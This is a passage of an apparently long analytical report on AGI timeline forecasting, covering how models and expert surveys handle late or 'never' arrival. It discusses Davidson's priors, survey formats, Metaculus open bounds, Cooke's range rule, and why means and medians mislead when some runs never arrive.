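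chance of AGI within n years = n / (n + X − 1)

This chance approaches 100% if people keep trying for long enough. To allow for impossibility, Davidson gave it an initial weight and updated that weight with the rule above. With X at 300, the curve puts 64/363, or 18%, of its probability in the 64 years to 2020, so an initial weight of 20% rises to 23%. The table gives Davidson's results for several starting points.

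| First-trial probability | Weight on impossibility by 2020, starting from 20% | AGI by 2036 with that weight | AGI by 2036 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% | 12% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% | 18% |

Past a certain point, raising the first-trial probability lowers the forecast, because continued failure becomes stronger evidence that AGI is impossible. Someone who gave the Dartmouth researchers a 10% chance of succeeding in their first year, and gave a 20% chance to AGI being impossible, should have concluded by 2020 that it was probably impossible. Davidson considers that update implausibly large and takes it as a strong reason to prefer first-trial probabilities below 1/20.

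Davidson's central estimate starts with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible and combines several kinds of trial, including versions that count researchers' work or compute instead of years. It gives AGI an 8% chance by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. The remaining 80% is the chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never. Most of it is late arrival, because under the calendar-year rule the failure to build AGI by 2020 raises the probability that it is impossible only from 10% to about 12%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, half of the curve lies beyond 2255.

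Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a summary of the report, concludes that allowing for impossibility has little effect on the results. This is right for 2036, where even a 20% weight takes only one percentage point off the central calendar-year figure. In the very long run, though, only that weight stops the curve from approaching 100%. (The summary also gives Davidson's best-guess first-trial probability as 4%. That is the chance of AGI by 2036, and the first-trial probability is 1/300.)

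Davidson also considered the possibility that AGI needs so many independent breakthroughs that a century of work would almost certainly fail. Davidson thought it unreasonable to be confident of this but reasonable to give it some weight, and did so by raising the weight on "impossible". This shortcut is fine for a forecast to 2036, because "impossible" and "extremely hard" both mean practically no chance by then, but a forecast to 2300 would need to separate them.

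One of the report's alternative models spreads probability evenly over levels of compute and assigns 20% to requirements above the computation of evolution. Cotra had used 10% for nearly the same claim a year before, and Davidson used 4% two years later. Both worked at Open Philanthropy. The fivefold range among such similar forecasts is a good reason to treat each of these numbers as rough.

### A slower route instead of a permanent zero

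Most people who doubt current methods expect some other method to work eventually. A modeller who puts their doubt into the never-mass turns "later" into "not at all". It is better to give the other methods their own curve:

F(t) = (1 − p − q) × G(t) + q × H(t)

Here q is the probability that current methods fail but others can work, G(t) is now the curve for current methods if they succeed, and H(t) is the probability that researchers have succeeded with another method by year t.

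Suppose q is 30% and the other route has a 1% chance of succeeding each year from 2026. The chance that it still hasn't succeeded by 2100 is 0.99⁷⁴, or 48%, so the overall probability of no arrival by then is about 14%. If the other route had no chance of ever succeeding, that probability would be 30%. The next table varies the assumption about the other route.

| Progress on the other route | Share of total probability still without AI in 2100 |
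|---|---|
| None, ever | 30% |
| Davidson's calendar-year rule, starting in 1956 | 25% |
| 1% a year | 14% |
| 1.6% a year, as the spreadsheet cells imply | 9% |
| 5% a year | 1% |

Under Davidson's rule, the yearly chance is only about 0.27% in 2026 and keeps falling, because the rule counts 70 years of failure and doesn't account for how much the field has grown. That seems too low for this purpose, because far more people and money now go into AI than ever before, and today's systems can help with the search even if they never become AGI. But if current methods disappoint, investors might lose interest in the whole field, as they did in earlier slumps. A rate of 1% or 2% a year seems a fair default, though it is a guess.

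The rate mostly affects probabilities for late dates. Over the next ten years, a 1% yearly chance restores less than 3 of the 30 percentage points, so near-term probabilities depend mainly on q. Raising q from 10% to 30% removes about a fifth of the probability that current methods deliver AI by any given date.

The formula still has a gap, because other methods matter in it only when current ones fail. Yudkowsky objected to Cotra's forecast on this point. If deep learning wasn't going to succeed until the 2050s, he argued, researchers would probably discover something better first. AI then arrives by whichever route finishes earlier. If C(t) is the curve for current methods, including the chance that they fail, and the two routes are independent, then:

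F(t) = 1 − (1 − C(t)) × (1 − H(t))

If C reaches 50% in 2053 and the other route has a 1% chance each year from 2026, H reaches 24% by 2053 and the combined probability is 62%. Adding the other route makes the median earlier, even though the modeller may have added it because they doubted current methods.

Astral Codex Ten concludes in its 2026 retrospective that Yudkowsky's either/or reasoning held up. The new paradigm hasn't appeared, but existing methods improved faster than Cotra expected, which was the other possibility. The closest thing to a break since 2020 came in 2024, with models that use more compute to reason before they answer, but Astral Codex Ten doesn't consider that change large enough to count as a new paradigm.

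A forecast can also express doubts about methods as a probability of success by a deadline. *Transformative AGI by 2043 Is Less Than 1% Likely* gives a 60% chance that researchers will develop all the necessary algorithms in time. The other 40% includes every case in which they succeed in 2044 or later, so it would be a mistake to use it in another model as the probability of "never". A commenter objected that the 60% seems to allow already for the many ways in which complicated projects go wrong, yet later steps in the estimate subtract more probability in case the algorithms run too slowly. Compute-based models can likewise count doubts about data or learning methods twice, if the upper tail of the training requirement already includes those doubts and the modeller adds a large q for them as well.

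### How large the share should be today

The best-known evidence for a large share is a survey in a March 2025 report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

That doesn't mean q is 76%, because a respondent who gives scaling a 40% chance and one who gives it 2% can both call success unlikely. The wording also seems to leave out improvements in algorithms, which timeline models count as progress within current methods. Even so, if the doubters gave success a 30% chance on average and everybody else gave it 80%, the average chance of failure would be 58%, far above Cotra's 10%.

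The prominent sceptics give more specific reasons. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that models trained to predict text don't understand the physical world well enough to plan in it. He works on systems that learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects that language models imitate people instead of pursuing goals and learning from their own experience. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks are unreliable on unfamiliar problems and need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning. Each of them favours another method, so their doubts belong in q rather than in the probability of "never".

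Fewer people defend a literal "never". Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), argue that human intelligence arises from a complex system that no mathematical model can capture, so no computer can reproduce it. Iris van Rooij and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), present a proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning the computation grows too fast for any real machine. But many problems that are intractable in general are manageable in the cases people care about, and a proof about the general problem doesn't show whether learning human-like behaviour is one of them.

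Astral Codex Ten, by contrast, argues that the record since 2020 favours current methods, because the scaling laws have mostly held. On this view, most people who still give distant dates expect the current paradigm to fail.

Some specific claims about what AI cannot do have also proved wrong. In a 2022 interview, LeCun suggested that no language model would learn from text alone that an object resting on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. Much stronger evidence came in 2026, when AI systems solved famous mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. This is very hard to reconcile with the idea that they only recombine what people have already written.

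People who think these results have shrunk the share can also argue from AI's growing role in AI research. If today's systems help find their successors, even a real limit in current methods might cause only a short delay. In the formula, that means a faster H as well as a smaller q.

The sceptics' best reply is that mathematics and programming are unusually favourable cases for current methods. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so developers can train a model on a clear signal of success. Learning a job over several months, working with physical objects and choosing worthwhile research questions don't offer such a signal, so success at proofs is weaker evidence about those abilities.

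Both sides can express the disagreement as a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the results of 2026 were if current methods lead all the way to AGI than if they don't. If the ratio is three, a modeller who started with q at 30% should lower it to about 13%, and one who started at 58% should lower it to about 32%. If mathematics is so special that the ratio is close to one, neither should change q much. A ratio of three seems reasonable, because the sceptics' case was partly about reasoning in general, not only about physical skill or learning on the job.

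The answer also depends on what counts as a current method. Someone who said in 2023 that scaling wouldn't be enough could call the reasoning models of 2024 a new method and claim to have been right. Cotra avoided this problem by defining success through compute, so any training run whose compute falls squarely within an anchor's range counts in favour of that anchor, whatever technique the developers use. Modellers who prefer to define q by technique should write down in advance which changes would count as new.

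For a model built now, a q of 10% to 30%, with a small but real chance of success each year, seems easier to defend than zero or one half. A literal "never" for technical reasons deserves at most a few per cent. The chance of a catastrophe or a lasting ban needs a separate estimate, since better algorithms don't make either less likely.

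## Late and "never" answers in surveys and on forecasting platforms

Modellers can check their probability of "never" against the answers of experts and forecasters, but the form of a question limits how much late or undated probability people can report. Some questionnaires include a "never" option, some cover only the next 40 or 50 years, and some instruct people to assume that the AI arrives. Two surveys of people with identical beliefs could therefore produce very different tails.

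### A box marked "never"

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, including the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of about 550 people invited, 170 replied. The survey asked when the probability of "high-level machine intelligence", able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For each level, respondents could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never".

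| Probability level | Median year | Mean year | Ticked "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 1.2% (2 people) |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 4.1% (7 people) |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 16.5% (28 people) |

Ticking "never" at the 90% level doesn't mean that AI is impossible. It means that the probability never gets as high as 90%, so the respondent gives more than 10% to no arrival at all. At the 50% level it means more than half, and at the 10% level more than 90%. If everyone answered all three parts consistently, these counts put limits on the average never-mass:

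lowest: (2 × 90% + 5 × 50% + 21 × 10%) / 170 = 3.8%

highest: (2 × 100% + 5 × 90% + 21 × 50% + 142 × 10%) / 170 = 18.4%

Cotra's 10% is well within that range. But respondents had to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the range doesn't account for catastrophes.

Müller and Bostrom excluded the "never" answers from their averages, so the median of 2075 describes only the people who gave a year. If the 28 "never" answers counted as later than any date, the median would move to the 60th percentile of the dated answers. Clipping them to 5000, the last year on the menu, would raise the mean from 2183 to about 2647. The exclusion hardly matters at the 50% level because it removes only seven people.

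The tick-boxes also seem to be noisy. On another question, 17.8% of respondents (about 30 people) agreed that no method would ever contribute to high-level machine intelligence. At least 23 of them must have either given a year for a 50% chance of it or skipped the question that asked for one.

A 2006 poll at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College, found a far higher share of "never" answers. Of 123 people, 41% said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. "Every aspect" is a demanding standard, and the audience was different. The format probably contributed too, because people had to choose one of five answers. Somebody who gave "never" a 40% probability and spread the rest over four periods might well choose "never", even while thinking that AI would probably arrive. On Müller and Bostrom's form, the same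 person would tick "never" only at the 90% level.

Surveys and forecasting platforms both miss people who refuse to answer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that their questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to reply and got three answers. None was later than its group's mean, but three answers are too few to show whether sceptics tended not to respond.

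### Three answers and a fitted curve

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI does not offer "never" as an answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers and repeated most questions from 2016 and 2022. Some respondents forecast when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others forecast when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts the technology.

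| Year with a 50% chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The gap of almost 70 years between the answers to the tasks and occupations questions in 2023 is strange, since an AI that can do every task should be able to do every job. The occupations question came after questions about four particular jobs, and only the tasks question included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science. Grace and colleagues don't know which of these differences matters.

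Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a gamma curve to the three points and then average everyone's curves, year by year. The gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ:

F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) × θᵏ) × ∫ s^(k − 1) × e^(−s/θ) ds, from s = 0 to t

The constant Γ(k) makes the total exactly 100%. For any k and θ, the curve approaches 100% as t grows, so it can't represent the view of someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI never arrives.

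A few respondents typed "never" or "infinity" anyway. Grace and colleagues recorded these answers as 100,000,000 years and found that their results didn't depend on the exact number. This is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose someone answers 20 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50%, and "never" for 90%. The best-fitting gamma curve passes through the first two points and misses the third. It reaches about 98% within 500 years, so the analysis treats a person who gave "never" more than 10% as nearly certain that AI will arrive. Replacing 100 million years with one million would change nothing, because the curve is practically at 100% long before either. (Someone who types "never" at all three levels fares better, with a curve that stays at zero for every year anyone would plot.)

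Hardly anyone answered "never" when asked to type a number of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers. For a 90% chance of automating every occupation, the median was 100 years and the mean was about a million. If each "never" answer counts as 100 million years, at most about 1% of respondents can have given one. For tasks, the share was below 0.5%. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, which had a "never" box, 16.5% chose it at the same probability level. The surveys are a decade apart and opinions had changed, so the question format may not explain the whole difference. But automating every occupation is a harder standard than Müller and Bostrom's, which was matching typical people in most professions, and should have produced more "never" answers. An empty field asking for a number of years seems to discourage them.

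Another cleaning rule affects very late answers. Some people typed a calendar year instead of a number of years, so the analysts subtracted 2023 from any answer between 2000 and 3000. The rule also changed answers in that range that were meant as a number of years, so 2,500 years became 477.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years, or 10, 20 and 40 for tasks. These were the median answers in 2023:

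| | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 40 or 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10%, 30% and 50% (40 years) |
| Every occupation | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0%, 2% and 10% (50 years) |

In the curves Grace and colleagues fitted, the chance of automating every task reaches 50% after 17 years for the first group and after 34 for the second. The researchers don't know which is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

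Part of the explanation may be that the first form requires a date for 90%, so respondents must give the milestone at least a 90% chance of ever happening unless they think of typing "never". The second form asks only about the next 40 or 50 years, so they can leave any remaining probability for later or never. This can't fully explain the effect, which also appears at probabilities well below 90% and for nearer milestones. For the job of retail salesperson, the median respondent asked for probabilities gave a 50% chance by 2043. About 85% of those asked for years gave 2043 or earlier as their date for 50%.

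With the second form, the late dates also depend almost entirely on the fitted curve. The median answers for occupations were 2% within 20 years and 10% within 50. A gamma curve through those two points reaches 50% after about 160 years. A Weibull curve, another common choice for waiting times, takes about 142 years, and a lognormal curve takes about 229. All three are below 1% at ten years, close to the median answer of zero. A curve that levels off at 45% could pass through the same two points and would never reach 50%.

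### What changes when somebody reanalyses the answers

Adamczewski tested whether the gamma curve had distorted the results. With two adjustable numbers, it can't generally match three points, and some individual fits were terrible. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The original method minimises squared differences between probabilities, so it counts an error of five percentage points near 99% the same as one near 50%, although the first is a much larger change in the odds. Adamczewski preferred the log loss, which for a stated probability p and a fitted probability q is:

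loss = −[p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

This rises steeply as q approaches 100% while p stays at 90%, so the fit must now account for the third point. Adamczewski also tried Weibull and generalised gamma curves, as well as "flexible" curves that pass through all three points exactly. None of these changes moved the combined curve much, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. But every family tested eventually reaches 100%, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if respondents could keep some probability for "never".

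How the analyst combines the curves matters much more. The published curves are means, whereas Adamczewski took the median probability in each year and pooled the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight.

| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

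(Adamczewski's rerun gives 2110 for occupations, where Grace and colleagues published 2116.)

The date of 2843 is due to a minority of respondents. By 2500, most respondents' curves for occupations are close to 100%, but enough are still low to keep the mean under 80%. The median doesn't depend on how low the lower half is. If 60 people out of 100 are certain that AI will arrive by 2100 and 40 are certain that it never will, the mean probability for 2100 is 60% and the median is 100%. Taking the median therefore removes the doubters' probability of "never" from the late part of the curve whenever they are outnumbered.

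In the reanalysis's main result, the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Adamczewski rates the effect of switching to the median as large, but has "very low" confidence that the switch is an improvement. The median's advantage is convenience, since taking the median year at each probability gives the same curve as taking the median probability in each year.

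The alternatives have trouble with extreme answers. Averaging the years fails because a few enormous values dominate. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives confident forecasts more influence. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, it gives 1.0%, where the ordinary mean gives 5.05%. But a single forecast of exactly 0% makes the whole result zero, and many respondents gave 0% or 100%. Adamczewski found that clipping the probabilities at 10% and 90% first roughly reproduced the ordinary mean, but didn't use this method for the headline result because it depends so heavily on the clipping point.

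The survey's headline figure is an 80% chance of full automation by 2103. The remaining 20% isn't an estimate of "never", because the curve keeps rising after 2103. The spread of opinion is more useful than the headline figure for setting the probability of "never". The middle half of respondents gave full automation by 2103 a chance of between 25% and 100%.

### Assuming that AI arrives

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave a date, assuming this happens. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

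The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, conditional on the event happening by 2100. Both groups gave that condition a median probability of 80%. The experts' conditional quartiles were 2039 and 2065. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% gives a rough unconditional forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. Their unconditional median would then be around 2057, seven years later than their conditional median.

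An exact answer requires each panellist's own figures, because the product of the medians isn't generally the median of the products. For example, three panellists might give probabilities of 90%, 80% and 30% for AGI before 2100, and probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90% for AGI by 2050 if it does arrive before 2100. Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but multiplying each panellist's own two figures gives 18%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 27%. The survey would also need another question, such as the chance of AGI by 2200 or ever, to divide the remaining 20% between "after 2100" and "never".

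The median date conditional on arrival this century can also become earlier when a forecaster becomes more doubtful that AI will arrive by 2100. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to arrival by 2050, 40% to the rest of the century and 20% to "later or never". The conditional median is 2050. If the forecaster then moves 20 points from the rest of the century to "later or never", the chance of arrival by 2050, given arrival this century, rises from 50% to 67%, so the conditional median moves earlier than 2050.

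In 2022 the institute ran a tournament that used two other formats. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, leaving 25% for later or never. When they were asked for the date when an AI would pass four specific tests, they gave a median of 2060 and a 95th percentile of 2120, leaving only 5% after that. The tests are probably an easier milestone, so the format explains only part of the gap. Definitions can matter as much as the format. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance that AI would be able to fully replace human labour by 2070, lower than the 21% chance a smaller group had given that Bostrom would affirm AGI's existence by 2050.

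### Open upper bounds on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where people compete to forecast future events. For a question about a date, each forecaster spreads probability over a range of years. If the upper end is closed, all of the probability must fall inside the range, which truncates the forecast. Metaculus' *Numerical question updates* introduced open ends, which let forecasters place some probability outside the range. A forecaster gets the same score for any date past the upper end, so probability placed there can cover "never" as well as "late".

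In that design, forecasters couldn't directly enter a probability for dates beyond the range. Metaculus calculated it from the part of their curve past the end of the range. On a logistic curve (like a normal curve with slightly fatter tails) with a median of 2060 and an upper quartile of 2075, about 5% of the probability lies beyond 2100. To raise this to 20% without changing the median, the forecaster would have to move the upper quartile to about 2092. Someone who expected AI either by 2075 or not at all couldn't enter that belief. Metaculus planned to add curves with several peaks, which would give forecasters much more control.

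According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, if the event happens inside the range, the score depends on the logarithm of the curve's height at that date. Metaculus adds a constant height of 0.01 to every curve, which limits how many points a forecaster can lose by giving the true date almost no chance. If the event falls beyond the range, the score depends only on the total probability the forecaster placed there. Under the plain log rule for a single outcome, a forecaster who placed 20% there would score ln 0.2, or −1.6, and one who placed 5% would score −3.0.

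An open end also lets a question resolve even if the event hasn't happened. *FOReCAst*, a dataset of forecasting questions, includes one about when George R. R. Martin's novel *The Winds of Winter* would come out. It resolved in December 2021 as "above_upper_bound", and the result would be the same if Martin never finished the book.

The timing of resolution could distort forecasts, though. A question about whether people will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve "yes" early but "no" only at the end. If scores covered only the time until resolution, forecasters could gain by predicting almost 100% at first and lowering it later. Metaculus prevents this by averaging scores over the question's whole planned life and counting the time after an early resolution as zero. Even so, unless AI arrives first, a forecaster who keeps 30% for "after 2100 or never" can't find out before 2100 whether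 that was wise, so track records will provide little evidence about forecasts of "never" for a long time.

Metaculus' *question writing* guide recommends making a question's range no wider than necessary and leaving an end open if there is even a small chance that the value lies beyond it. A modeller who uses a forecast from the site should therefore note where the range stopped and how much probability lay outside it.

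### Cooke's range rule

Surveys that ask for percentiles have to decide what happens beyond the last one. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out a widely used answer in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), as part of a method for combining expert judgements. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the unknown quantity. The experts also answer test questions with known answers, and those who do well get more weight. Cooke's method spreads each expert's probability evenly between neighbouring percentiles, but the outer 5% on each side has no natural end. The analyst therefore takes the lowest 5th percentile from any expert, L, and the highest 95th percentile, U, and usually extends the range by 10% on both sides:

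lower limit = L − 0.1 × (U − L)

upper limit = U + 0.1 × (U − L)

Suppose three experts estimate the years until AI arrives. Their lowest 5th percentile is 3 years, and their 95th percentiles are 40, 80 and 200 years. The upper limit is then about 220 years. The lower limit is about −17, which the analyst has to replace with zero because AI hasn't arrived yet.

This truncation affects only the ends of each curve. No expert's curve includes any probability of a wait longer than 220 years, but the percentiles the experts stated, including the median, are unchanged. At the upper end, at most 5% of each expert's probability can be misplaced.

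The shape of that 5% depends on the other experts' answers. It is spread over 20 years for the expert with a 95th percentile of 200 years, and over 180 years for the one who said 40. If a fourth expert joins with a 95th percentile of 1,000 years, the upper limit rises from 220 years to about 1,100. The curve for the expert who said 40 then gives about a 4% chance to waits of more than 220 years, up from zero, although that expert's answers haven't changed.

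The rule fails if an expert answers "never" for the 95th percentile, because U becomes infinite. The analyst would have to ask separately for the chance that AI ever arrives, and use Cooke's method only for the arrival date, assuming that it does.

For a training requirement, the choice of scale matters more than the 10%. If the experts' answers run from 10²⁵ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP, extending the range by 10% in orders of magnitude adds 1.5 at each end and puts the upper limit at 10⁴¹·⁵ FLOP. Extending it by 10% in raw FLOP puts the upper limit at 1.1 × 10⁴⁰, only 0.04 orders of magnitude above the highest answer, and the lower limit below zero.

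## Reporting results when some runs never arrive

People who say they have a "two-year AGI timeline" rarely explain which number they mean. They might mean the median, the single most likely year, or the average over only the cases in which AI arrives, and these can be years apart within one forecast. The average of the speaker's full distribution, which many listeners would guess is meant, doesn't exist if the speaker gives any probability to AI never arriving.

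### Why the average has no value

Suppose a forecaster gives "never" a probability of 1%, and the other 99% has an average date of 2045. To get a finite overall average, the forecaster has to pick a year to stand for "never". The year 10,000 gives an average of about 2125, and the year 1,000,000 gives about 12,000. Picking a later year always makes the average later, with no limit. Without a stand-in year, the average is infinite if "never" counts as infinitely late, and undefined if "never" isn't a date at all.

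Another way to calculate the average wait is to add up, year by year, the probability S(n) that AI still hasn't arrived after n years:

average wait = S(0) + S(1) + S(2) + …

With a never-mass of p, every term is at least p, so the sum grows without limit. But a forecast can lack a finite average even with no never-mass. Under the calendar-year rule in Davidson's 2021 report, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, S(n) is 299 / (n + 299). AI is certain to arrive eventually, but S(n) shrinks so slowly that the sum still grows without limit. The first thousand terms total about 440 years, and the first million about 2,430.

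The median is much more robust. A percentile has a date if the cumulative curve reaches it, so a 10% probability of "never" leaves only the percentiles above the 90th without dates, and the median has a date as long as more than half of the probability does. The drawback is that the median gives no information about anything later.

The most likely year, or mode, usually comes before the median when the late tail is long. Kokotajlo's 2026 distribution for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then and a median of 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) adds another possible summary, the date a model produces when every input is set to its median. This date can differ significantly from the median of the simulated dates.

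Several newspapers had confused these numbers. They compared the group's old modal year with the new model's date at median inputs, and they attributed to Kokotajlo a forecast based on his colleague Eli Lifland's inputs. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035.

### The mean in Davidson's results

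The published results of Davidson's main run include a mean, even though 11% of the runs don't reach full automation before 2100.

| Tasks that AI could readily automate | 10th percentile | 20th | 50th | 80th | 90th | 99th | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2027.7 | 2030.0 | 2038.3 | 2058.8 | 2088.2 | ≥ 2100 | 2046.5 |
| 100% | 2029.6 | 2032.7 | 2043.3 | 2070.3 | ≥ 2100 | ≥ 2100 | 2051.5 |

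Epoch AI's instructions for the code don't explain how the mean treats the undated runs. The program could have counted them as arrivals in 2100, which is clipping, or left them out. If it clipped them, the average date m over the runs that do arrive satisfies:

0.89 × m + 0.11 × 2100 = 2051.5

This makes m about 2045.5. If the program instead left out the undated runs, 2051.5 is already the average over arrivals, and clipping would have given about 2057.

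The percentiles are strong evidence of clipping. Spreading the runs evenly between neighbouring percentiles gives an average arrival date of about 2047. This should be slightly too late, because arrivals thin out over time and bunch towards the early end of each interval. An average of 2045.5 fits that well, whereas 2051.5 would require the runs to bunch towards the late end.

A mean formed this way depends on where the simulation stopped. If it had run to 2200 and none of the undated runs had arrived by then, the mean would have been 2062.5, with every date before 2100 unchanged. Medical statisticians call this quantity a "restricted mean". It is a reasonable way to compare two versions of a model with the same horizon, provided it is labelled as counting all later arrivals as 2100. The label matters here because this table is prominent. Epoch AI, which coded the model, recommends the Monte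 Carlo analysis in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* as a good summary of the most plausible scenarios.

*Takeoff speeds update* gives a mean of 2030, which seems to be a plain average of the dates in its three scenarios. These reach full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035, for an average of about 2029.5. The average is finite only because all three scenarios reach full automation.

### Two meanings of "≥ 2100"

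In the row for full automation, the 90th and 99th percentiles have the same entry, but the 90th probably has a date after 2100 and the 99th has none. The never-mass in Davidson's run is 4%, so the curve can't rise above 96% however long the simulation runs. It stands at 89% in 2100, and reaching 90% takes only one more percentage point from the 7% of runs in which supply was too slow or hit a ceiling.

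Cotra's forecast is less clear. It gives a 78% probability of AI by 2100 and lists its 90th percentile as "after 2100". If the whole 10% reserved for requirements above every anchor is permanent, the probability can't exceed 90%, and it reaches 90% only if AI eventually arrives in all of the other 12% of cases. Almost 5 of those 12 percentage points come from the evolution anchor, where compute supply might need many more decades of economic growth. However, the spreadsheet appears to reduce the 10% to 3% by 2100. In that case, the slow cases make up 19 points, and the 90th percentile could well be a specific date.

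Fitting a curve to fill in missing percentiles can misrepresent a forecast. In a review of timeline forecasts, Epoch AI fitted a gamma curve to Karnofsky's estimates of 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. The curve assigned dates to the remaining third of the probability, which Karnofsky hadn't done, and so has a 90th percentile of 2241. The fit left out Karnofsky's estimate of more than 10% by 2036, and it gives a 24% chance of arrival by 2030 and a 10th percentile of 2024. Epoch AI warned that the curve would miss important aspects of Karnofsky's beliefs, but readers can easily copy the percentiles without the warning.

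Leaving out the undated cases also makes the median too early. Among the runs that arrive by 2100, Davidson's median is about 2041 instead of 2043. Cotra's is about 2046 instead of 2052, a larger shift because more of the probability is missing.

### Takeoff speeds among the runs that arrive

Davidson's main subject was takeoff speed, the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson reports it only for runs that reach full automation by 2100. Some condition like this is unavoidable, since a takeoff that never finishes has no length. But the cutoff removes slow takeoffs more often than fast ones. For example, a run that reaches the 20% level in 2090 stays in the sample if its takeoff lasts five years but not if it lasts fifteen.

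The table of dates puts bounds on how many runs this could affect. Between 90% and 99% of runs reach the 20% level before 2100, and 89% reach full automation, so between 1% and 10% were partway through takeoff when the simulation stopped.

Runs with high training requirements are the most likely to miss the cutoff, and Davidson found that they also tend to have slower takeoffs. Low requirements are associated with small gaps between partial and full automation. With low requirements, takeoff also starts while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so developers can cross much of the gap by raising that share. At a given requirement, though, a small gap delays full automation, so the cutoff also removes some fast takeoffs, but probably fewer of them than slow ones.

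The distortion is largest if every excluded run would have had a slower takeoff than any included run. The median over all runs is then the 56th percentile of the included runs, because they make up 89% of the total and 50 / 89 is 56%.

| Percentile | Takeoff in years, arrivals by 2100 only | If every excluded run was slower |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | just under 4 |
| 80th | 7.6 | about 12.5 |
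| 90th | 12.5 | none |

This problem should therefore have little effect on the estimated chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year, but it could make the estimated chance of one lasting more than a decade much too low. Davidson's personal 90th percentile is 20 years, well above the simulation's 12.5, but the difference is due to other factors, such as delays in deploying AI and the extra work of gathering data.

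The effect of the condition is easy to confuse with other differences between published figures. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years, conditional on AGI before 2100, and a median AGI date of 2045. Conditioning moves the median earlier, so it can't explain why that date is later than 2043. The two sets of results probably come from different versions of the inputs.

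### Long tails in recent forecasts

A forecast that AI will arrive soon can still have a very long late tail. In December 2025, Lifland's forecast for AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff had a median of 2032.5, with a 10th percentile five years earlier (2027.5) and a 90th percentile more than fifty years later (2085).

Part of this tail came from Lifland's judgement rather than the model. The AI Futures Project explains that Lifland's inputs produced a median in late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. Lifland then adjusted the forecast, mainly to account for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. These adjustments moved the median by less than two years and the 90th percentile by 23 years.

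The tails for superintelligence are longer still. In January 2026, the ranges from the 10th to the 90th percentile were 2027 to 2195 for Kokotajlo and 2028 to 2165 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had given only a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. His range may be the model's output before any personal adjustments, but if it and the 6% describe the same overall view, he gives at least a 4% chance that AGI arrives by 2050 and superintelligence doesn't arrive by 2195. A late date for superintelligence therefore needn't imply a late date for AGI.

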